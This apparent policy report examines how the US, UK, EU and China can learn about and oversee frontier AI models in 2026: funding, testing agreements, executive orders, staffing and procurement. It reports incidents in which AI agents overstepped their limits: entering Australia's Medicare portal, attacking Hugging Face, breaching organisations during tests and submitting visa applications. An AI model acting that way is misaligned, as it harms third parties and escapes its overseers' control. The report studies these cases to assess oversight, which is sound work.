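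A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the real need was "closer to $100 million a year". He had already proposed an amendment to put that figure in the bill, but withdrew it. FedScoop reported that he did so because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead cited a procedural rule that capped the bill at $20 million, so on either account that figure is not an estimate of what CAISI's work would cost.

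The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Even if the bill became law, Congress would have to approve the funding separately.

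Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal 2027 either, although the year began on 1 October. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported on 20 November that talks had stalled, a stopgap law would expire on 11 December and a government shutdown was becoming more likely. Stopgap laws normally continue the previous year's spending, which is $10 million for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers, about 8,000 times CAISI's present budget.

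CAISI also has problems that more money would not fix. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that this will lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and funds. Outsiders can't check which is happening because the assessments are unpublished.

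In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, acting through its AI Office. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

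This can give Brussels early warning that a powerful model exists, but it does not require routine testing before release. The AI Office may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The rules apply to developers that put models on the European market, so the Office has less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

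China has no close equivalent of AISI. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, therefore has a legal right to check many models before their public launch, which British and American testers do not have. But the checks concentrate on forbidden content, especially political content, and a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass them. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies with no regulatory power of its own.

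| Body | Money and staff | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million a year; over three times CAISI's staff | None | By agreement with the developer |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus a loan | None | By agreement; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; more than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Can demand documents and access, order changes and impose fines | Can demand it in certain cases; no routine test before release |
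| Cyberspace Administration of China | No comparable public figure | Can keep a public service from launching | Assessment before public launch, mainly of content |

A state that combined Britain's testers with Europe's legal powers would be better informed than any of these four.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In June, the United States tried to get better information about frontier models with an executive order on their cyber capabilities. The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service explainer for members of Congress, notes that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

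The administration had argued about it for months. President Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final text allows up to 30. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, called this the most significant change and a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation.

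The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a procedure.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a *covered frontier model*.
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests.
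3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is above a threshold.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

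The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer can skip the procedure. The order says that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that hid its intentions from its developers, might not count as covered if it were mediocre at hacking. CAISI does test for biological and chemical dangers, but the order doesn't give it a leading role. The National Law Review notes that NIST, which has traditionally led work on AI standards, is only consulted, while the NSA director makes the decision. Giving the NSA this power makes sense if the government mainly fears cyberattack, because the agency knows a great deal about hacking, but it makes less sense if the government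 wants to know everything important about a model.

Governments have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and detailed results might tell attackers which models to use. Biometric Update accepts that classifying some details may be justified. But it objects that the order requires no public criteria, no unclassified summary of the results and no way to challenge a decision, so smaller developers and independent researchers can't tell where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Publishing a summary would meet much of this objection without revealing the test questions.

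### Was the framework built, and who joined?

The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. AI firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details ahead of a White House meeting on 4 August, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

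*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. By that account, the main American laboratories have all agreed, including Meta, the one that had held out in June. It is hard to say how firmly they are committed, because the terms are secret. The White House had no plans to publish them, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found no change on 10 September.

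The framework's text was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because AISI's best work depends on early access to American models, and a secret clause in the framework could end that access without any decision by the British government.

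Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Conner infers that OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic.

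The Center for American Progress often criticizes the Trump administration, and Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the order of events supports him, because a request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government that has just taken a competitor's models off the market. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked one. Export controls gave the administration much of the same power over Anthropic.

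Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger for the June decision was a message from Amazon about a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence. According to Transformer's later account, the people who mattered were presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had competent testers and useful information from industry, but no agreed rule for which results should lead to which actions.

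Threats of this kind may also distort the information the government receives. A company that thinks an alarming test result will block a product launch has a reason to show officials less, or to show it later, though fear of unannounced export controls could lead it to share more to avoid a surprise. Clear rules on what follows from a bad result would reduce the incentive to withhold or delay information, but the public can't tell whether the framework contains any.

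### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Much of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the access. The company found out in August, when between 44 and 74 days had already passed. If it had told the government immediately, the government would have known 10 to 40 days sooner. To avoid the rest of the delay, either OpenAI or the Australians would have had to notice the access themselves.

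The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools, came to light much faster.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 22 July | Representative Obernolte cites the attack at a House hearing |
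| 26 August | Reports by OpenAI and outside investigators describe the attack in detail |

The early dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August. Hugging Face raised the alarm, and OpenAI identified its own agents four days later. An August investigation by the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents had been involved in the surrounding activity and that about 700 had joined the attack. Officials who relied on public sources had to wait six weeks for these findings.

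According to public accounts, no government agency was the first to discover either incident. This is common with ordinary hacking, which the victim or a security company usually notices first. But officials have been relying on frontier AI developers to know what their own systems are doing, and even an honest developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the Medicare access, and it traced the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had spoken about it.

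The Hugging Face attack and several incidents at Anthropic all happened while the developers were testing their models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The June order offers little protection against such accidents, because its procedure is designed for preparing a model's release and starts only when a developer asks. To catch these accidents, a government would need to know how laboratories isolate and monitor their models during tests.

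At the hearing on 22 July, Obernolte said that the "loss of control at OpenAI" showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. More money would let CAISI test more models, but its voluntary agreements don't oblige a company to report an accident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced the day after the hearing, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

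The EU's AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If the same rule had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 5 September at the latest. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, and Australia would have depended on the office to pass it on.

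The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but it defines the term mainly by death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. If an AI system enters a health insurance portal but injures nobody, the law may not require a report. To spot trouble early, a government would have to collect reports of minor intrusions and near misses as well. Companies will object to the extra paperwork, and officials will have to review many routine reports.

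The June order set up one new channel, a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury, in which companies and infrastructure operators can share the software flaws they find and agree on which to repair first. It does not collect accounts of what AI systems have done. A binding CISA directive of 10 June requires civilian agencies to decide which flaws to repair first by asking, among other things, whether attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw and how much control they would gain. This should make federal systems harder to break into, whether or not anyone reports attempted break-ins.

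## Do governments have the organisations and the staff?

A government that learns of a dangerous model needs someone with the authority to decide how to respond and enough skilled staff to carry out the decision. In June 2026, when the United States applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, it had competent testers but no agreed procedure for deciding how to act on their results. It has since set up bodies and hiring programmes, though most of the bodies can only advise.

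### Who is in charge in the United States?

President Trump's fullest instructions on the subject are in NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of 5 June 2026. It applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. They must adopt frontier models quickly, adapt commercial systems where possible, make sure the systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. The White House set four tasks with a 90-day deadline and seven with a 120-day deadline.

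| Subject | Deadline (2026) | What officials had to do by then |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 3 September | Issue an updated directive, then review it every year |
| AI in national security computer systems | 3 September | Issue a policy on its governance |
| Sensitive matters | 3 September | Issue a classified annex |
| Computing facilities | 3 September | Write a roadmap |
| Purchasing | 3 October | Review and update procedures |
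| Theft of American AI technology | 3 October | Develop partnerships with willing companies |
| Shared data and models | 3 October | Initiate exchanges between agencies |
| Reserve of outside experts | 3 October | "Initiate efforts to establish" it |
| Training | 3 October | Develop and implement a curriculum |
| Risks of AI in government systems | 3 October | Develop a joint strategy for White House review |
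| Testing methods | 3 October | Submit standard methods for White House review |

All the deadlines have passed, but outsiders have no reliable count of how many tasks the agencies finished on time. The memorandum does not require a public progress report, the annex is secret, and the risk strategy and testing methods go to White House officials before publication. Some tasks are also easy to complete on paper. For example, an agency told to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve could comply by holding a meeting.

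The memorandum does not put one person in charge of all this. Ten senior officials have a part in the risk strategy alone. Three write it, three more coordinate with them, and four in the White House review the draft. This may produce a document that every department can accept, but any of the ten can slow it down.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is looser still. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the text covers internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Trump called these voluntary principles "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise but no law. It might still hesitate after seeing what export controls did to Anthropic in June, but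 that threat comes from government powers outside the accord.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

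The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The White House released few details, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained a copy of the force's charter. Under the charter, as summarised in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the force must work with the Pentagon, the FTC and the Justice and Homeland Security departments to recommend changes to the law. One possible change is a legal duty for AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, perhaps through automated alerts.

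That would close part of the gap that the summer's incidents exposed. Another case came to light in the autumn: Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk cited. Clayton mentioned the case when explaining why the force was considering compulsory reporting, and said companies were responsible for what their products did. But a duty to report breaches might not cover applications like these, because submitting them doesn't involve breaking into a system.

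The force met for the first time in mid-October. It adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said afterwards that the members had agreed on a way to ensure that companies carried out the accord. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor described one possible method, in which independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. This is only an idea so far, but it would go well beyond the voluntary accord.

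Clayton's strengths as a coordinator include access to intelligence on foreign laboratories and direct access to the president. He also used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that he has pointed to the commission's risk-management methods as a model for AI. But he already has a full-time job running American intelligence, and he had his Senate confirmation hearing only in July. His agencies also can't tell him much about American laboratories, because the law limits what they may collect.

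The force can use the powers its members already hold. Ferguson's agency can sue companies that deceive consumers, Kupor can change hiring rules, and Michael can influence military research. These officials can do a lot without a new law if they agree, but only Trump or Wiles can settle a disagreement, and neither has much time to spend on AI policy.

Other departments have started to organise around the force. On 13 October the attorney general set up a task force at the Justice Department to coordinate criminal and civil cases about AI misuse. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that the task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When asked, prosecutors must notify the task force at the start of an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. These notices help the department avoid contradictory cases, but the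 task force adds another body to a field that already includes the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI.

Critics in Congress doubt that a presidential task force will last. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Politico reported that the White House had not told several influential Republican senators about its plans. The task force may later need their votes for its recommendations.

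The Office of the National Cyber Director is an example of a more durable office. Congress created it by law in 2021, made the director subject to Senate confirmation, and gave the director the job of reviewing agencies' cybersecurity budgets. The director can still lose arguments inside the White House, but a president cannot abolish the office without Congress. Congress could give an AI coordinator the same standing.

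### Who controls money, staff and law elsewhere?

A coordinator can make other departments act if it controls budgets, staff or legal powers. Otherwise, it can only invite people to meetings and hope that the head of government supports it.

| Coordinator | Budget | Staff | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | None announced | Leaders have other full-time jobs | Can recommend changes |
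| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (UK) | Its own, within limits that the Treasury sets | Its own, including AISI | Can prepare bills, but AISI has no regulatory powers |
| European Commission | Runs EU programmes with money that member states and the European Parliament approve | Its own, including the AI Office | Proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
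| Communist Party leadership and State Council (China) | Direct spending through ministries and state bodies | The party controls senior appointments | Can order ministries to issue binding rules |

Britain's science department is an ordinary ministry with its own money and staff. In July 2024 the government announced that its main digital teams would move there, so that one department would both test frontier models and help the rest of the state use AI. But its minister can't order the health service to hire engineers or tell the defence ministry what to buy. When the department wants other departments to do something expensive, it has to persuade them and usually the Treasury as well.

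The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI companies among the three democratic systems, including powers that Clayton lacks. However, the member states keep control of their own armed forces and intelligence services, so the Commission does not have the intelligence that Clayton has. If a model became a military threat, the Commission could order its developer to withdraw it from the European market, but twenty-seven governments would decide separately how to defend themselves.

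In China the party leadership controls all three. The party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, with the science ministry as its working office. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to spread AI through the economy and told the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, to coordinate it. Provincial officials have a strong reason to cooperate, because the party decides their promotions. The same pressure gives officials a reason to report that they have met their targets for AI use whether or not the systems work, which can make the information that reaches Beijing unreliable.

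By this test, the American coordinator is the weakest of the four, although the United States has the leading laboratories and far more money. A determined president can make up for much of that weakness by intervening personally. This works better for one urgent decision, such as blocking a model, than for tasks that need attention every week for years, such as training staff.

### How much AI expertise does the American government have?

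The best public evidence comes from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The think tank analysed agencies' mandatory lists of AI uses from 2023 to 2025 and federal job listings since 2016. It also studied official guidance and public comments, and interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies.

In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. The uses ranged from office tools to medical services and law enforcement. Five large agencies listed more than half of them. Large agencies listed an average of 211 uses, medium-sized ones 48 and small ones 5, so a small agency may have almost no experience with AI when it has to deal with a problem.

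Nearly 60% of these uses for which agencies gave a status were pilots or had not yet reached deployment. Brookings takes this as a sign of rapid growth, which is plausible, but pilots also accumulate when agencies can't turn them into working services. Researchers would have to follow the same projects from year to year to tell which explanation is right, but the government's combined lists have often left out the identification numbers needed to do this.

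Agencies also fill in the lists themselves, and some counted ordinary statistical software as AI while others did not. Clearer instructions probably account for part of the growth. The Pentagon and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. The figures are therefore better evidence about benefits offices and hospitals for veterans than about the agencies that would respond to a hostile AI system.

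The job listings suggest that expertise is scarce. Of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016, a little over 1,600, or just under 3%, mentioned AI. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, when the Biden administration was hiring for AI roles and the government posted 318 AI listings. From the start of 2025 until the study appeared in April 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

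Job listings are an imperfect measure of expertise because they don't show whether anyone took the job or how good that person was. Searching them for mentions of AI will also miss skilled engineers whose job descriptions don't include the term. Brookings found that even some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption did not mention AI or technology. The true number of experts could well be higher than the listings suggest, but it would have to be many times higher for most agencies to have a team that could question a laboratory's engineers on equal terms.

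### Pay, dismissals and short-term hiring

Federal pay is one reason for the shortage. Pay for most salaried civil servants was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while a frontier laboratory may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Special programmes can pay more, but few agencies use them widely. The Brookings interviews and data also pointed to slow hiring, especially for jobs that need a security clearance, and to poor prospects for promotion. A specialist may accept lower pay for interesting work, then leave because the only way to be promoted is to give up that work and become a manager.

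The workforce cuts of early 2025 made this worse. The Biden administration had expected to hire about 250 AI and related specialists by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. New federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which can last up to three years, so someone who joined in 2024 could be among the first dismissed, however rare their skills. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many AI specialists the government lost, but it closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies, and many people left the U.S. Digital Service.

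Technologists who had turned pilots into working services told Brookings that they had needed a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment. Some senior officials did not understand AI, and others had no money to spare for it. The administration had also linked AI to job cuts, which gave staff a reason to avoid tools that might replace them.

The Trump administration's main effort to add technical staff is the US Tech Force, which brings engineers into government for two years. When the programme launched in December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) hoped to recruit about 1,000 people for the first group. About 500 had started work by 17 November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). In August, OPM also told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal for early-career workers to make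 up at least 33% of outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

The government has spread the five hundred engineers across many agencies, and many will probably work on old payment systems and websites. That work is useful, but it won't help the government judge whether a new model is dangerous. The engineers could make a real difference there if most of them worked in the few offices that deal with frontier models. Their two-year terms are also short. An engineer who spends six months waiting for a clearance and learning how the agency works has only eighteen months left, and then leaves with that knowledge. For this reason, Brookings wants permanent technologists to work alongside the temporary ones. It also warns about conflicts of interest, since a temporary official may hope to work next for a company that the agency supervises.

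The reserve of outside experts in NSPM-11 is meant instead for emergencies, because a government can't keep enough specialists on its payroll to handle every one. Like military reservists, these experts would keep their ordinary jobs until officials needed them, for example if an AI system attacked several power companies at once. The government would have to check their backgrounds beforehand, agree with their employers on when to release them, and hold exercises so that everyone knew whom to call.

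The best-qualified reservists may also work for the company whose system caused the emergency. The reserve would then have to either exclude the people who know the system best or let the company influence the investigation. The memorandum leaves such details to OPM. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a civilian digital reserve, which led to bills that Congress did not pass. In *China's Sputnik moment*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, Siskind (2026) asked whether Trump's reserve would succeed where the earlier proposal had stalled.

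Britain has similar problems, though its civil service is very different. In a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI, and 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half the roles in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the year before. It also found that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated.

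AISI is the main exception. It has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, far above normal civil service pay, and it offers researchers early access to unreleased models, which few other employers outside the laboratories can match. Its record suggests that a government can recruit excellent people for one small institution even if the rest of the state struggles to hire them. A tax office can't easily do the same, because it needs many more engineers and its work is less exciting.

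### Does slow adoption weaken oversight?

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Lizka Vaintrob argues that the shortage of expertise is dangerous because a government that is slow to use AI will lose the ability to oversee those who use it well. As AI lets companies work faster and attempt more complicated things, officials who rely on older methods fall further behind and have less capacity to respond to dangers from AI and to check the power of private firms. A crisis may also force them to adopt AI in a hurry, before they have learned to do so safely.

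Suppose a laboratory must record everything its AI agents do during tests, and the agents produce a million lines a day. An inspector who reads the record by hand can check only a tiny sample. With a good AI tool, the inspector can search all of it for signs of an escape, but has to know when the tool is likely to miss something. If the inspector borrows the laboratory's own tool, the inspection depends on the company being inspected.

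This shows how the problem could arise, but there is little evidence that it already has. Much of the evidence for a gap comes from job listings and surveys, which measure how much governments and companies use AI and how many specialists they seek, not how well officials supervise anyone. Officials can also oversee some things without using them much. An aviation regulator needs people who understand aircraft, but it does not need to run an airline. AISI finds weaknesses in frontier models while other parts of the British state use outdated computers, so one skilled body can make up for some slow adoption elsewhere.

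Gallup's surveys show rapid growth in AI use among American public-sector workers, which weakens the claim that governments are standing still. If this continues, the gap in everyday use may close without a special programme. But most American public employees work for state and local governments, many of them in schools. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot counts towards Gallup's total, but this doesn't help any federal agency supervise OpenAI. Officials who use a model every day learn that it can give wrong answers that sound confident, which may help a little, but supervising a laboratory takes much more specialised skills.

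Faster adoption could even make oversight worse if agencies buy systems they don't understand. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details. Agencies class a use as high-impact when an important decision rests mainly on the AI's output. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. The agencies may have done some of this risk management without recording it, but an agency that cannot document its checks on its own systems will find it hard to demand better records from a company.

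Vaintrob recognises that hasty adoption is also dangerous, so her argument supports careful early practice more than speed. The most valuable places to start are probably the offices that test models, investigate incidents and defend networks, because their staff would learn to use AI and to supervise it at the same time. Giving every federal employee a chatbot would raise adoption figures faster but do less for oversight.

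Ideally, researchers would compare countries to see whether states that adopt digital tools early have more or fewer failures with AI. The paper *The Chancellor Trap* compares how digitised countries' administrations are with the number of AI incidents on public record, but its statistical evidence is weak. Public records are also a poor measure of failure, because a digitised state has more systems that can go wrong, a free press reports more failures, and a secretive government can keep its total near zero. Better comparisons would require governments to count failures in their own AI systems by the same method, including those no journalist noticed, and publish the results.

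## How do governments buy AI, and why does it take so long?

Governments with few engineers have to buy most of the AI they use. Contractors were involved in 72% of the American government's fully deployed AI uses whose origin is known. Among projects not yet in service, Brookings found a roughly even split between contractors and agencies' own staff. Agencies may have gained skills and so rely less on contractors for newer projects. Another explanation is that agencies may be able to build prototypes themselves but need a company to turn them into working services. The second explanation fits better with the shortage of specialists, and if it is right, a government can't use AI much faster than it can buy it.

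### The steps of an American purchase

Suppose a federal agency wants a model that summarises medical records for the staff who decide disability claims.

1. **Stating the need.** Officials write down what the tool must do, how it must protect the records and how they will compare offers. This makes it harder to pick a favourite supplier first and find reasons later. It can take days or many months.
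2. **Budget request.** An agency may spend only what Congress has approved, which gives elected representatives control of public money. Brookings notes that budgeting starts about a year and a half before the fiscal year. For money to spend from October 2026, the agency had to start planning in spring 2025.
3. **Solicitation.** The agency publishes its requirements and invites offers, so that any qualified company can compete. Companies normally get at least 30 days to reply to a large solicitation, though agencies can allow less time for commercial products.
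4. **Award.** Officials score the offers, negotiate and record their reasons. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 129 contracts related to weapon systems. The time from solicitation to award ranged from less than a month to more than four years. A record-summarising tool should fall towards the lower end.
5. **Protest.** A losing company can complain to the GAO, which has 100 days to decide. If the company complains quickly enough, the agency must normally stop work on the contract until then. Protesters got some form of relief in about half of the cases in fiscal 2024, so this step does catch mistakes.
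6. **Security authorisation.** Software needs formal approval before it may run on government systems. A cloud service usually goes through FedRAMP, a central programme whose approvals every agency can reuse, and then each agency grants its own *authorisation to operate*. In July 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, said it had cut the final FedRAMP review from more than a year to about five weeks. The agency's own approval can add months. The software team 18F once reported cutting this step from six months to 30 days.
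7. **Deployment.** Staff connect the tool to the agency's records, set up accounts and train users. If the agency wants to survey the public about the results, it may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which Brookings says takes six to nine months.

If it took six months to choose a supplier, the full 100 days to settle a protest and six more months to approve the software, the claims staff would get their tool almost three years after budgeting began. Many purchases are much faster, because an agency can often pay from an existing technology budget, most contracts attract no protest, and security work can begin before the award.

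The budget is the hardest step for an agency to speed up. In June 2025 the White House requested $19 million for an account that supports oversight of federal technology, plus $45 million for the Department of Government Efficiency. FedScoop's *Executive branch budget pact includes IT investments, less for DOGE* reported that congressional negotiators settled on $8 million for the account, which House Republicans said would fund the department. The negotiators agreed in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. Congress can act faster in an emergency, as it did when paying for advance orders of COVID-19 vaccines.

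Some money is available outside the yearly cycle. The Technology Modernization Fund, which also lent money to CAISI, has supported $51 million of AI-related projects, including $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy. But applicants must write detailed plans covering several years, and they generally have to repay the money from future savings or budgets, so an official who isn't sure that a pilot will work has good reason not to apply.

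### Why AI fits this process badly

AI suppliers keep changing their models after the sale, so an agency can't inspect a model on delivery and expect it to be the same a year later, as it could with a vehicle. Companies and others who answered a White House request for comments complained that FedRAMP and agencies' own authorisations assess software at one point in time, and that major changes usually trigger a new assessment. The agency can refuse updates, but then its staff use an ageing model that the supplier may soon retire. If it accepts every update, it may end up using a model it never tested.

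The price is also hard to predict. AI companies increasingly charge for *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rather than for each user. An agency whose 10,000 employees each use $5 worth of tokens a month would spend $600,000 a year. If 200 programmers, 2% of the staff, then started running AI agents that used another $500 per programmer each month, the yearly bill would triple to $1.8 million. A company can decide that the extra work is worth the money, but a federal agency cannot spend more than Congress approved. It must take the money from something else or ration a tool that is working well.

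Public test scores are also a poor guide to how well a model will handle the agency's own work. To find out whether a model can summarise disability records, officials could take several hundred old cases, have experienced staff agree on what a good summary must contain, and give the same cases to each supplier's model. They would count mistakes that could change a decision separately from harmless ones, and repeat the test after each major update. This isn't technically difficult, but it takes time from the agency's most experienced staff. The agency also may not be allowed to put real medical records into a system it hasn't yet authorised. It can begin with invented records, though these will probably be tidier than real ones.

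### Faster routes and their costs

Congress and the agencies have created several ways to shorten the process.

| Route | How it saves time | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | Falls outside most procurement law | Standard protections on price and competition, and most chances for losing companies to protest |
| Commercial solutions opening | The agency describes a problem, and companies send short pitches | Easy comparison, because each company may offer something different |
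| Government-wide price deal | The GSA negotiates once for everyone | Terms that suit a particular agency, and often a stable price |
| Framework contract | Agencies order from suppliers that have already qualified | New suppliers, if the list is closed |

Other transaction agreements go back to NASA's early years, and the Pentagon uses them mainly for research and prototypes. If the Pentagon chose a company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, it can award that company a much larger production contract without a new competition. The original, less formal competition may therefore decide who supplies the armed forces for years. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit popularised commercial solutions openings, which often end in an other transaction agreement, and it aims to go from pitch to agreement in 60 to 90 days.

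All of these routes still require security authorisation and deployment, and the Pentagon's experience with frontier laboratories suggests that those steps can take longer than making the award.

### The Pentagon's agreements of 2025

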